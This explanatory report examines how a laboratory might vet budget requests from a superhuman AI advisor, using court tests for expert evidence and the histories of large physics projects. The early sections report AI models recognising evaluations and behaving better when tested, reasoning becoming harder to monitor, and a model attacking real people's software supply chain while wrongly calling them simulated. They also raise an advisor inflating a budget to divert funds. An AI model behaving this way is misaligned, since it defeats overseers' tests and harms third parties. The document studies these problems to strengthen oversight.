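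Developers' own assessments are somewhat more reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. Misalignment means behaviour or aims that conflict with what the developer intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the independent evaluation group METR, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They also questioned the report's methodology.

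The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The low estimate of catastrophic risk is less reassuring for a laboratory with a superhuman advisor than for most users of AI. The laboratory consults the advisor for its capabilities, but the main reason for the low estimate weakens as those capabilities grow. Even if catastrophe is unlikely, the advisor could be much more likely to divert part of a grant to another purpose.

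### Models that suspect a test

An advisor's good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this problem in pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

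A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring changed behavior. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored what they found. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

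In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a laboratory that tells a model it is in a trial will see better conduct than it would without telling it.

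Written explanations are also becoming less informative about how a model reached its answer. ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. An innocent explanation of a budget is therefore weaker evidence of an innocent purpose than it would have been a year earlier.

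An honest system can also notice a test, so none of this shows that a model has bad aims. In one set of evaluations, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the evaluation.

### Mistake, habit or hidden goal?

Suppose the search for a new material needs $10 million, and the advisor asks for $50 million. It may have made an honest mistake, or its training may have taught it that panels approve ambitious plans. Or it may want the other $40 million for a different purpose. The request could be identical in each case, so the director has to look at how the advisor's requests change with the circumstances.

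| What the director changes or examines | Honest mistake | Habit of pleasing | Another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor learns that the panel prefers cheap plans | Request stays the same | Request shrinks | Request may shrink |
| The laboratory offers compute that can run only the planned simulations | Advisor accepts | Advisor accepts | Advisor may lose interest or object |
| Errors in past requests | Unrelated to what the panel likes | Follow the panel's taste | Largest for flexible resources such as compute |

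These patterns are predictions from the definitions, and nobody appears to have tested them on resource requests. They are also imperfect, since an honest advisor might object to restricted compute because the restriction really would spoil the plan. The direction of the error is another clue. Current agents usually underestimate what they need, so a budget five times too large is slightly surprising as a mistake.

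The experiments by Højmark and colleagues are a careful version of the first row. They can distinguish an honest mistake from a habit of pleasing the grader, because a system that is merely wrong about costs has no reason to change its estimate when its beliefs about the grader change. If the estimate does change, the experiments cannot show whether the system has a habit of pleasing the grader or has another goal that makes approval useful.

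Real behaviour may not fit any one column. In July 2026, during AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI investigated the incident, and in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

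The model appeared to have made a factual mistake about whether the people were real. But the mistake permitted the actions it needed to finish its task, and the model often answered correctly when asked directly. An advisor could arrive at an inflated budget in the same way, through an argument that looks sincere but contains a convenient error. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A laboratory could apply a similar rule to budgets by counting how often an advisor's errors favour a larger grant, instead of excusing each one separately. It could also ask a fresh copy of the advisor, with no request pending, what the plan should cost.

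The right remedy depends on the cause. Records of what similar work cost can correct an honest mistake. If the advisor has a habit of trying to please, the developer should change what it rewards, and until then the panel should avoid revealing what size of budget it favours. These measures offer little protection against an advisor with another goal. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. The director therefore cannot reliably estimate the probability that the advisor has another goal, which she needs for the calculation with Bayes' rule. She should prefer protections that work whatever the advisor's aims are, starting with providing resources that suit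 the stated plan and are useful for little else.

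## What can the courts' tests for expert evidence contribute?

Judges often have to rule on expert testimony about subjects they may never have studied. When one side in a lawsuit objects that an engineer's or toxicologist's opinion is unsound, the judge decides whether the jury can hear it. The US federal courts have had a common set of tests for this decision since 1993. Judges developed them for human witnesses, so most of what they imply for an AI's resource request rests on analogy. But a federal committee has spent more than three years considering how to regulate AI output as evidence, and one of its drafts deals directly with systems that nobody can explain.

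### How judges screen experts

In 1923 a federal appeals court refused to admit an early lie detector test because the relevant scientists did not generally accept it, and many other courts adopted general acceptance as their standard. The Supreme Court replaced that standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The case concerned two children born with serious defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the published data.

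The Court held that an opinion does not need general acceptance, but that the trial judge must first check that it rests on a reliable method. It named five things a judge may consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards that control how people use it
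- whether the relevant experts generally accept it

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges added the question of whether the experts had reached their opinions through research they were already doing or had developed them in order to testify, and they ruled against the families.

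In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies of infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs, but he was an adult with much smaller exposure. The Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and need not accept a connection between them that rests only on the expert's word.

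*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended these duties to experts who rely on experience rather than science. A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger, and an expert who inspected the tyre by sight and touch blamed a defect. His rule was that a tyre was defective unless it showed at least two of four signs of misuse. Nobody showed that other tyre experts used this rule, and he could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Court stressed that the judge should ask whether a method supports the particular conclusion in dispute, not just whether inspecting tyres by hand is generally sensible.

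Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the resulting requirements. Expert testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

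### Applying the tests to the $50 million request

The courts' burden of proof is easy to apply to AI advisors, and it matters a great deal. If critics had to show that the advisor's plan was unsound, the plan would pass, because nobody can show that. If the advisor's sponsors have to show that its method is reliable, the fact that the director's panels found no mistakes won't help them much, and they will need other evidence.

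In court, the standard of "more likely than not" applies to the reliability of the method, not to the truth of the conclusion. Requiring every research plan to be more likely than not to succeed would rule out cheap experiments with a one-in-five chance of success, which may be excellent investments. The director can instead require good evidence that the advisor's forecasts are reliable, and then fund a plan that it gives a 20% chance of success if the payoff is large enough.

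The courts' error-rate test also works well for AI advisors, because people can count errors without following the reasoning. Following *Kumho Tire*, the director needs the advisor's error rate on plans like this one. She can also ask for its error rate on budgets, although the advisor may have far fewer finished projects to count.

The testability criterion partly applies. Even a very alien theory can make testable predictions, since anyone will be able to see whether the new material survives. However, the judge in a *Daubert* hearing also asks whether somebody has already tested the theory, and the direct test here is the $50 million campaign. The director would have to find a prediction that is cheaper to test. For example, if the advisor's unfamiliar way of sorting materials is sound, it should correctly rank alloys that the laboratory has measured but never published.

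Standards can control how people use the advisor but not how it reasons. The laboratory can fix the version of the model, record every instruction and ask the same question several times in separate sessions. If the answer changes between sessions, the laboratory has reason to doubt it. A stable answer is less informative, because a system can repeat the same mistake each time.

Peer review is much less useful here, because reviewers cannot assess the advisor's argument. They can still review the tests that people have run on the advisor, as they would any other scientific work. General acceptance is also a weak guide, since laboratories that use the advisor may only be copying one another. It also counts against original methods. None of the specialists recognises the advisor's way of sorting materials, so the director would have to refuse the request under the 1923 rule.

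The appeals court's extra question may be more helpful than either. The director can check whether the advisor sorted materials the same way on earlier problems, before $50 million depended on the method. A language model can produce a new argument for a request in minutes, so an argument that first appears in the request deserves more suspicion.

*Joiner* and the last requirement of Rule 702 both require someone to examine the steps from the data to the conclusion. If the director applies them strictly when no human can follow those steps, every request fails, including the sound ones. Strictness makes sense for human experts because one with a good argument can usually explain it, so an expert who can't is probably hiding a weakness. With a superhuman advisor, sound and unsound plans may be equally hard to explain, in which case the lack of a clear explanation is no evidence either way.

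Some gaps are visible without following the argument, though. A judge with no training in toxicology can see that an infant mouse given a massive dose differs from an adult electrician. If all the advisor's data came from samples at 800°C and the material must survive 2,000°C, the director can see that the conclusion goes far beyond the data and ask what justifies the extrapolation.

### Measuring the errors of unexplained judgment

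Courts already admit testimony from fingerprint examiners, whose reasoning is partly uncheckable. An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known finger and judges whether they are similar enough to have the same source. Examiners can point to the features they used, but the United States has no fixed rule for how many matching features are enough. American courts have admitted this evidence since 1911, and for a century almost nobody measured how often it was wrong.

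In 2004 the FBI matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert appointed by the court agreed on the match. They were all wrong, and the Spanish police traced the print to another man. The FBI examiners who checked the match already knew their colleague's conclusion, and Goldman warned that this kind of agreement could be worthless.

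In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgment, people should treat the examiner as a black box. That means giving many examiners many cases with known answers and counting the errors. According to PCAST, experience, professional standards and confidence cannot replace this measurement.

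PCAST's main example was a study that the FBI helped carry out after the Mayfield mistake. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. In 520 of these pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 224 they came from different fingers. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive, and they did not know how many pairs matched.

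The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons between usable marks and prints from different fingers, or about 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 450 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, or 7.5%, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would have caught all six.

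Leaving out the inconclusive answers, PCAST counted 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604. It said that, allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306. A second study, by the Miami-Dade police laboratory, found 42 false matches in 995 comparisons, or 1 in 24. As many as 35 of those may have been clerical errors, and without them the rate was 1 in 137. On this evidence, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method but warned that false matches were probably more common than jurors would expect. It did not accept matching bullets to guns as a valid method, because only one properly designed study supported it.

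In 2021 the US Justice Department rejected PCAST's claim that only such studies can establish an error rate and argued that scientists can validate a method in other ways. That may be true when examiners can explain and check their steps. It seems much less likely for an AI advisor whose steps nobody can follow, because the main alternative to such studies is to examine the steps.

### A black-box test for an advisor

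Scientists have already used a test of this kind on AI. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have asked entrants to predict the structures of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold2's results in 2020 convinced many biologists that it was accurate, although nobody could explain its individual predictions. This is evidence that a black-box test can establish the reliability of an opaque AI system, but applying that conclusion to research plans relies on an analogy with protein structures.

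The laboratory could test its advisor on finished projects. The advisor would see only what was known when each project began, and would say whether the plan was going to work. Several features of the fingerprint study seem worth copying:

- The answers must be unpublished, since the advisor may have read everything that is public.
- The failures should include plans that looked promising to specialists, just as the fingerprint researchers chose prints that looked alike.
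- The advisor should be free to answer "inconclusive", and the laboratory should report how often it does so.
- The laboratory should count the bad plans that the advisor endorses separately from the good ones that it rejects.
- Somebody other than the developer should choose the cases and score the answers.

The advisor should not know exactly how many of the plans succeeded. PCAST criticised older firearms studies in which every bullet matched one of the guns provided. Examiners could work out some answers by elimination, which made their error rates look far too low.

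Sample size is the most serious obstacle. Suppose the test includes ten plans that failed, and the advisor endorses none of them. An advisor that typically endorsed 26% of bad plans would still get this result about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate was below 5%, the laboratory would need 59 failed plans without a single wrong endorsement. Few laboratories have 59 well-documented failures in one narrow field, and scientists rarely publish their failures. Laboratories that expect to rely on AI advisors would therefore benefit from carefully documenting their failed projects now.

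The director also has to consider what share of the plans would work. Suppose an advisor endorses 90% of plans that would work and 5% of those that would not. If half the plans it judges would work, about 95% of its endorsements are correct. If only 1 in 20 would work, which may be realistic for an ambitious search for new materials, only about half of its endorsements are correct.

An AI is easier to test than a fingerprint examiner in one respect, because a laboratory can test the same model that will make the request, as long as the developer doesn't change it in between. The 2011 study measured the errors of examiners as a group, and PCAST wanted separate evidence that the particular examiner in a case was competent. But a second AI system is probably a worse safeguard than a second examiner, since the five agents in the LabBench study shared many of their errors.

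The fingerprint examiners knew they were taking part in a study and may have been more careful than usual. An AI advisor that recognises a test raises the same problem, perhaps a worse one if its aims are bad. A black-box test, like any record of correct forecasts, also doesn't show whether the advisor will use the resources as agreed.

### Proposed Rule 707 and AI output

Rule 702 already covers an expert's opinion that relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the system's output alone or through a witness who merely operated the software. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

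The committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025 (Furman, 2025, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the proposed text, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if the evidence met the requirements of Rule 702. The rule covered output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, but exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

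The Justice Department's representative cast the committee's only vote against publishing the rule. According to the National Law Review, the department thought that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule only tried to predict future needs. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. According to Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the rule would make it harder to admit routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others warned that parties with little money could not afford the technical experts they would need.

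The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, made a different criticism in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), arguing that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, not less. Other commenters had a related concern that the rule would let parties present AI conclusions without an expert.

The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often functions like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Furman reports that of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

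The committee then revised the draft to refer to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and to repeat the four requirements of Rule 702 in full. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

A draft note to the revised rule addresses systems whose results nobody can explain. Under the note, the court should usually find that the party offering such evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party may overcome this if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and if validation studies, for example, establish a low error rate. The committee compares such a system to a human expert who relies on experience, who must also show that the experience leads to reliable conclusions.

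This is close to PCAST's answer, and it avoids the main fault of a strict reading of *Joiner*. An unexplained method starts at a disadvantage but can be accepted if its measured performance is good enough. Under the draft, the human expert must describe the training and the tests but does not have to follow the reasoning behind each output. A director could ask the engineers who built or evaluated her advisor for the same description.

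The draft note also lists questions for a judge to ask, and most of them suit a resource request. Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the present case? Can other people reproduce or audit the output? Have evaluators independent of the developer examined the system, and did they have real access to it?

Furman also notes that opponents cannot cross-examine an AI process as they can a human witness. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether anyone can really test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The difficulty is smaller for a laboratory, where a panel can question a language model for as long as it likes and put the same question to many fresh copies. But the model's answers may not describe the computation that produced the plan, so the panel should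 use questioning to look for contradictions rather than to satisfy itself that the reasoning is sound.

None of this has legal force. On 7 May 2026 the evidence committee decided not to publish the revised rule for a second round of comments until technology experts and others had examined it in the autumn. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the process, also took no action to advance the rule when it met on 3 and 4 June. The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary and, if so, how to write it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

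The delay is weak evidence against the approach in the draft note, because the Justice Department and the Bar Association argued that existing rules already keep out unreliable AI output. Most of the dispute is about whether courts need a separate rule, how broadly it should apply and who should pay for the experts.

### Do judges apply the tests well?

In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges. About nine in ten supported the role that *Daubert* gave them, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of what it means to test a theory by trying to refute it, and about as few clearly understood error rates. Large majorities understood peer review and general acceptance. The judges therefore best understood the two factors that are least useful for judging reasoning that humans cannot check.

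In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that an expert wanted to present. In some versions, the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no reliable difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence.

Real cases show a similar weakness. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, ruled that fingerprint examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, partly because nobody had properly measured their error rate. He reversed himself two months later. Courts went on admitting fingerprint evidence, although the first large study of examiners' error rate did not appear until 2011, 18 years after the Supreme Court told judges to consider error rates. After PCAST's report, most judges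 continued to admit the methods it had criticised.

Defenders of *Daubert* can reply that the surveys and experiments test judges working alone. In a real case, lawyers for each side have a strong incentive to explain the other side's mistakes, and the judge can appoint neutral experts. In the 1990s a federal judge appointed a panel of scientists in the litigation over silicone breast implants, and the panel found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question. The surveys are also more than 20 years old, and many judges have had scientific training since then.

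These replies are reasonable for human experts, but neither opposing lawyers nor a neutral panel could find the errors in uncheckable reasoning. They could still criticise a badly designed test of the advisor. A laboratory has an advantage over a court here because its director and staff probably understand error rates much better than the judges in the survey did.

*Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision* (Dixon and Gill, 2001), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined 399 federal court opinions. It found that judges scrutinised experts more closely after the 1993 decision and excluded more of their evidence for several years, after which the exclusion rate fell. One explanation is that lawyers had stopped offering the weakest experts. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Cheng and Yoon compared states that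 kept the 1923 *Frye* standard with states that replaced it, and found no evidence that the choice made a difference in injury cases.

Neither study could show whether judges were admitting better science, because courts seldom learn which experts were right. A laboratory that adopts similar tests could more easily find out whether they work, because it will see how the projects it funds turn out. It should also fund a few requests that fail the tests, to estimate how many good ones it is turning away.

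### Ruling on the past, investing in the future

A court has to decide a dispute about past events using the evidence that exists. Robert Joiner's lawyers could not run an experiment on him to find out whether PCBs had contributed to his cancer. The judge could only admit or exclude the experts' opinions, and could not legally delay the case ten years for better studies.

Judges have some room between admitting and excluding expert testimony. Some have let firearms examiners testify only that a particular gun cannot be ruled out as the source of a bullet. A funder has far more room, since it can grant part of a request and use the results to decide about the rest. It can also use weak evidence that a court would exclude. Courts keep shaky expert testimony from juries partly because jurors may give it too much weight, whereas the director can give the advisor's opinion the small weight it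 deserves.

This difference should change how a laboratory uses the courts' tests. A judge must exclude an expert's opinion if the party offering it cannot show that the expert's method is reliable, even if further research might support the opinion. An advisor may fail the same test only because the laboratory has finished too few projects to measure the advisor's errors. The director can then collect more cases, for example by having the advisor predict the results of fifty small experiments that the laboratory already planned to run.

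## What happened when scientists asked for very large projects?

Fifty small experiments can show whether an advisor predicts small experiments well, but some requests are for projects that nobody can try cheaply first. Politicians have often faced such requests for accelerators, observatories and space missions. In 1993 a member of the US House subcommittee that funds physics told an Energy Department official that "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing", according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993).

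These requests only partly resemble those from AI advisors, because other physicists could follow the arguments even when politicians could not. But most of the outcomes are now known, so people can ask which of the four claims were true.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was an American plan for a ring of about 10,000 superconducting magnets in a tunnel 87 kilometres around. It would have smashed protons together at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), about 20 times the energy of any machine at the time. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass.

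An expert panel advising the Energy Department unanimously endorsed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983, and President Ronald Reagan approved it in January 1987. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Superconducting Super Collider* (1987) that scientists were highly confident the machine would meet expectations. The department put the cost at $4.4 billion in 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation, and said its estimate was accurate to within 10%. In 1993, Rezendes told a House subcommittee on behalf of Congress's auditors that the estimated total had passed $11 billion (*Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, 1993).

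The magnets accounted for much of the increase. New calculations showed that the beams would lose too many protons. The resulting redesign cost about $2 billion and helped raise the official estimate to $8.25 billion by January 1991. Wolfgang Panofsky, a leading accelerator physicist, proposed reducing the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. A panel of physicists unanimously backed the full 40 TeV in 1990, according to Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian who co-wrote a history of the project.

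The new estimate still left out $1.2 billion in costs that the department expected to fund from elsewhere. This included $543 million for the detectors, which the collider needed to record collisions. Officials told the auditors that they had always left such costs out of accelerator estimates. The Clinton administration then proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which added at least another $1.6 billion. Together, these additions raise the $8.25 billion estimate to just over $11 billion.

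Some officials may have expected this. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal department estimate in autumn 1990 put the eventual cost at $11.8 billion, a few months before the department published its figure of $8.25 billion. One high estimate among several does not prove that anybody lied, but Congress would have wanted to know about it.

The plan also relied on $1.7 billion from other countries, of which about $15 million had arrived by December 1992. The Reagan administration had promoted the SSC as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it. European countries were planning their own collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Webre (1988), an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, had already called contributions on this scale unlikely in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting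 Super Collider*. He pointed out that Japan's whole particle physics budget was about $210 million a year, a comparison anyone could make without understanding the physics.

Management was poor as well. The SSC went through four project managers before the physicist John Rees took over in 1992, according to AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC*. The contractor's cost-tracking system produced its first monthly report in December 1992 and was still inaccurate six months later. Raddick reports that Thomas Kirk, a senior member of the project, said the manager overseeing magnet design had no experience with magnets.

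In October 1993 the House voted 282 to 143 to cancel the SSC, with about $2 billion spent and a fifth of the work complete, according to Time. Few opponents disputed the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead them in the House, called the SSC "good science" that the country could not afford. Several Nobel laureates in other branches of physics also opposed it, and *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) describes their fear that it would take money from their own fields.

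Many politicians concentrated on the parts of the project they understood. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a supporter, said the programme was beyond most politicians' comprehension, so small sums spent on scandalous things were about all they could follow. Investigators had found lavish parties and $56,000 worth of potted plants at the project's Dallas headquarters. A panel that cannot assess the main argument for an AI's request could similarly give too much weight to whatever it can assess.

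CERN's Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) would probably have found it too. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, the physicist John Gunion estimates that the SSC would have produced about half as many Higgs events as CERN's machine, which would have been enough. So the physicists seem to have been largely right about the science, although this is an inference about a machine that never ran. They were wrong about the cost and their ability to manage the project.

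The physicists may also have asked for a bigger machine than they needed. Physicists found the Higgs boson at the LHC at 7 to 8 TeV, about a fifth of the SSC's planned 40 TeV. Riordan argues that a 20 TeV collider would have found the particle and would probably have survived the budget cuts. He thinks 40 TeV was mainly a political choice, because a smaller machine would have raised the question of why the United States did not just join CERN. But nobody in 1990 knew how heavy the Higgs boson was, and a more powerful collider could also have searched for heavier particles. Still, the panel's unanimity was weak evidence, since its members came from the field that would receive the machine.

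Rising costs alone did not cause the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). The cost of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) rose by more than half, from 2.8 billion to over 4.3 billion Swiss francs, and CERN still finished it. The LHC had an existing tunnel, one project leader throughout construction, and money from more than 20 countries.

### LIGO, Webb and Mars Sample Return

Some experts doubted that the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) would work at all. LIGO uses lasers to look for gravitational waves, ripples in space that change the length of its four-kilometre arms by much less than the width of a proton. In March 1991 the astrophysicist Tony Tyson told the House science committee that the proposed $211 million observatory would not be sensitive enough, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Congress nearly blocked the money in 1990 and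 again in 1991, according to AIP. In 1994, however, the National Science Foundation committed almost $300 million, Live Science reports.

LIGO's first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. After an upgrade that cost about $200 million more, LIGO detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes in September 2015. Scientists have since made more than 300 detections, according to The UnPopulist's *The Administration’s Foolish War on Basic Science*. Tyson was arguably right about the first detectors, but LIGO's designers had planned from the beginning to improve them.

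The James Webb Space Telescope had a much larger overrun. In 2009 NASA set its cost at about $5 billion and its launch for 2014. It launched in December 2021 at a cost of about $10 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024). The telescope works extremely well, and astronomers have used it to find galaxies from the first few hundred million years after the Big Bang.

Outside reviewers had the most influence on Mars Sample Return, a plan to bring back rocks that the Perseverance rover is collecting. NASA at first limited the American share of the cost to less than $3 billion. In 2020 an independent board found the plans virtually impossible to carry out. A 2022 survey of planetary scientists' priorities put the cost at $5.3 billion (*NASA scrambles to find viable path for Mars Sample Return*, Physics Today). A second board then put the probable cost at $8 billion to $11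 billion and saw almost no chance of meeting the 2027 and 2028 launch dates. As one check, the board looked at how much the costs of two earlier Mars rovers had grown after reaching the same stage (Mars Sample Return Independent Review Board, *Mars Sample Return (MSR) Independent Review Board-2 Final Report*, 2023).

NASA has since ended the mission because of its cost. For 2026, Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but nothing specifically for this one, according to Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*. In January 2027, NASA will start a year-long study of other ways to retrieve the samples. China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and return Martian samples to Earth in 2031.

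| Project | Value | Success | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Real, but other fields disputed its priority | Likely, but never tested | Far too low: $5.3 billion became over $11 billion | Minor misuse, politically costly |
| LIGO | High | True after an upgrade | Too low: $211 million became almost $300 million, plus the upgrade | No known problem |
| Webb | High | True | Far too low: $5 billion became $10 billion | No known problem |
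| Mars Sample Return | Few dispute it | Unknown | Far too low: under $3 billion became $8–11 billion | No known problem |

Scientists asked for too little money in all four cases, but none of the projects has clearly failed to do what they said it would. Funders have good reason to distrust scientists' budgets, but four famous projects are too few to show that they should trust scientists' physics. The builders of Isabelle, an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, also expected their machine to work. The Energy Department abandoned it after many technical problems, and few people outside physics have heard of it.

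### The benefits nobody sees

Nobody sees the benefits that a cancelled project or a refused request would have produced. If the National Science Foundation had given up on LIGO in 2010, people would remember eight years without a detection and an astrophysicist's warning. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cancelling Webb in 2011, when it was already years late. If Congress had agreed, the telescope might now have the same reputation as the SSC. The SSC is unusual because a similar machine later showed what it could have found.

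Finished projects mislead in the opposite direction because the successful ones become famous. People remember that Webb was worth the extra $5 billion and forget overruns that achieved very little. A director who learned only from well-known cases would probably be too forgiving of low estimates. Counting ordinary projects as well corrects for this.

### How often do large projects overrun, and why?

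*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. After allowing for inflation, the average overrun was 28%, with averages of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over the 70 years studied.

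Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical mistakes cannot explain this pattern, because they would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and forecasters would gradually learn from them. He proposes two other causes, optimism and strategic understatement. Optimistic planners assume the project will go roughly as intended and give too little weight to what could go wrong. Other promoters deliberately give a low figure because it is more likely to win approval, and they can expect governments to keep paying once construction begins. AIP reports that a congressman asked Walter Massey, then director of the National Science Foundation, whether projects such as LIGO take on "a political life of their own" once started, and that Massey said yes, amid general laughter.

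It matters which cause is at work. Optimistic planners should welcome better data, while strategic ones will look for a way around it.

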